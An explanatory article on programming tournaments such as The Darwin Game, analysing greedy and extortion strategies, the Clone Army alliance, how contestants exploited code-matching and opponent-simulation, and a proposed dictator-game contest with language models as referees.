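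A player who always names 3 demands three fifths. If the opponent names 2 in a fraction f of turns and 3 in the rest, the greedy player averages 3f and the opponent 2f. Naming 0 or 1 instead of 2 lowers only the opponent's payoff. The greedy player therefore always gets at least one and a half times as much as the opponent, whose best reply is to name 2 every time. This is very close to extortion with χ = 1.5, but it requires no memory or access to the opponent's code, because any refusal leaves both players with nothing.

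Each program started with 100 copies, which the organiser paired at random for matches of at least 100 turns. A program's share of all the points became its share of the population in the next round. Programs could read their opponents' source code, and two copies of the same program automatically got 2.5 each per turn. Unlike an ordinary extortioner, a greedy program therefore lost nothing when it met a copy of itself.

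### Whether the greedy programs found anyone to yield

Multicore, who also entered this tournament, planned for greedy opponents. In the early rounds, his EarlyBirdMimicBot gave in to a program that named 3 ten times in a row, unless it could simulate that opponent and find a better response. Later it switched to a tougher strategy. One of lsusr's own programs, Silly 2 Bot, always named 2, which meant giving in to every greedy opponent.

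In the discussion under the concluding post of *The Darwin Game*, someone suggested that a bully could have done well. Multicore replied that only a couple of programs would give in, usually after ten turns or more, and that a group of allied programs called the Clone Army responded to attackers in a way that left the attackers with less than they would have got by cooperating. Yudkowsky recommends this kind of partial refusal.

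A rough calculation supports Multicore. Suppose an attacker names 3 for the first ten turns of a 100-turn match and its opponent refuses every time. If the opponent then gives in for the rest of the match, the attacker gets 270 points, compared with 250 from sharing equally throughout. If the opponent keeps refusing and the attacker goes back to sharing, the attacker gets 225. On average, the attack beats equal sharing only if more than five in nine opponents give in. An attacker that never backs down needs even more of them to give in, since it gets nothing from the others. A reader of Mowshowitz's original *The Darwin Game* had noticed the same trade-off, writing that always playing 3 would raise his score relative to his opponent's but greatly reduce his own total.

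Silly 2 Bot did better than people expected. In an unofficial run, which left out one program by mistake, it survived until round 43, longer than several versions of tit-for-tat. Multicore's explanation was that the early population contained many attackers and unpredictable programs, and that giving in to them immediately was a sound choice.

There is less evidence about greedy programs meeting each other. From round 100 on, a program called MeasureBot named 3 until its opponent gave way. A commenter on the later rounds of *The Darwin Game* predicted that two or more programs of this kind would "quickly destroy each other until only one remains". This follows from the rules, since two such programs get nothing from a match with each other, while each still gets 2.5 from its own copies. In the official run, MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds, lost the lead to EarlyBirdMimicBot and died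 out at round 436. But the population records don't isolate matches between greedy programs, so its decline could have other causes.

EarlyBirdMimicBot won the official run, which lasted 1,208 rounds. The runner-up, a simple cooperative program by a player called Insub, chose at random between a high and a low number until its number and its opponent's added up to 5. From then on it copied the opponent's last number, so the two programs took turns getting the larger share.

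### A group that recognised its members

The Clone Army is the closest practical counterpart to extortion programs that don't extort their own copies. Its members submitted programs with a common section of code. Each program compared that section with its opponent's, cooperated if the two matched, and became increasingly aggressive towards outsiders. Members could add their own code, which would take over in round 90.

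The aggression seems to have hurt the clones. In a comment on rounds 10 to 20 of *The Darwin Game*, Multicore observed that they were losing ground and argued that without a critical mass, their hostility would hurt them more than their opponents. Seven or eight clones died out between rounds 42 and 60 of the unofficial run, and the alliance also failed to last until round 90 of the official run. This fits the earlier calculation that a program that cooperates only with its own kind must make up more than half the population to spread against programs that resist it.

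Multicore was also an impostor. He had joined the alliance, obtained its code, and spent more than eight hours looking for a way past its test. The test treated an invisible character as the end of a line, but the programming language Python did not. He replaced line breaks with this character, which turned the rest of the common code into a comment that Python ignored. His program still passed as a clone, but it ran his own instructions from the start. It cooperated with both clones and outsiders, while those two groups fought each other. Comparing entire programs would have stopped him, but then members couldn't have added any code of their own.

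### The danger of running an opponent's code

MeasureBot gained part of its early lead by exploiting AbstractSpyTreeBot, a rival that ran its opponents' code to predict their moves. When AbstractSpyTreeBot ran MeasureBot, MeasureBot's code replaced AbstractSpyTreeBot's method for choosing numbers with one that always returned 0. MeasureBot could then name 5 every time and won their matches 500 to 0. Any program that runs its opponent's code to simulate it risks similar tampering.

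In the theory of program games, a simulated opponent can only return an action, but here it could also rewrite the program simulating it. The extortion program would be just as vulnerable, since it runs its opponent's code in more than half of its games. Multicore was worried about such attacks, so he let his program simulate only opponents whose code contained at most two opening brackets. This rule was so strict that his program simulated only two others, both submitted by friends to help him. The organiser of Manifold's second contest isolated the programs from each other to prevent such attacks, but Multicore found that simulations then often ran out of time.

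### An open contest with language models as referees

In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum, and the other can't refuse. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, invited readers to submit strategies for a version in which the strategies are open. The post asks whether such strategies will converge on conditional cooperation, on reciprocal fairness or on exploiting others first, and whether language models could act as referees or even as players. It reports no results, so it adds no evidence about whether greedy strategies succeed.

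A referee that can interpret ordinary language could make such contests more informative, because people could enter without knowing how to program. Having to write in Scheme kept some people out of Mennen's tournament and led others to submit simpler programs than they had planned.
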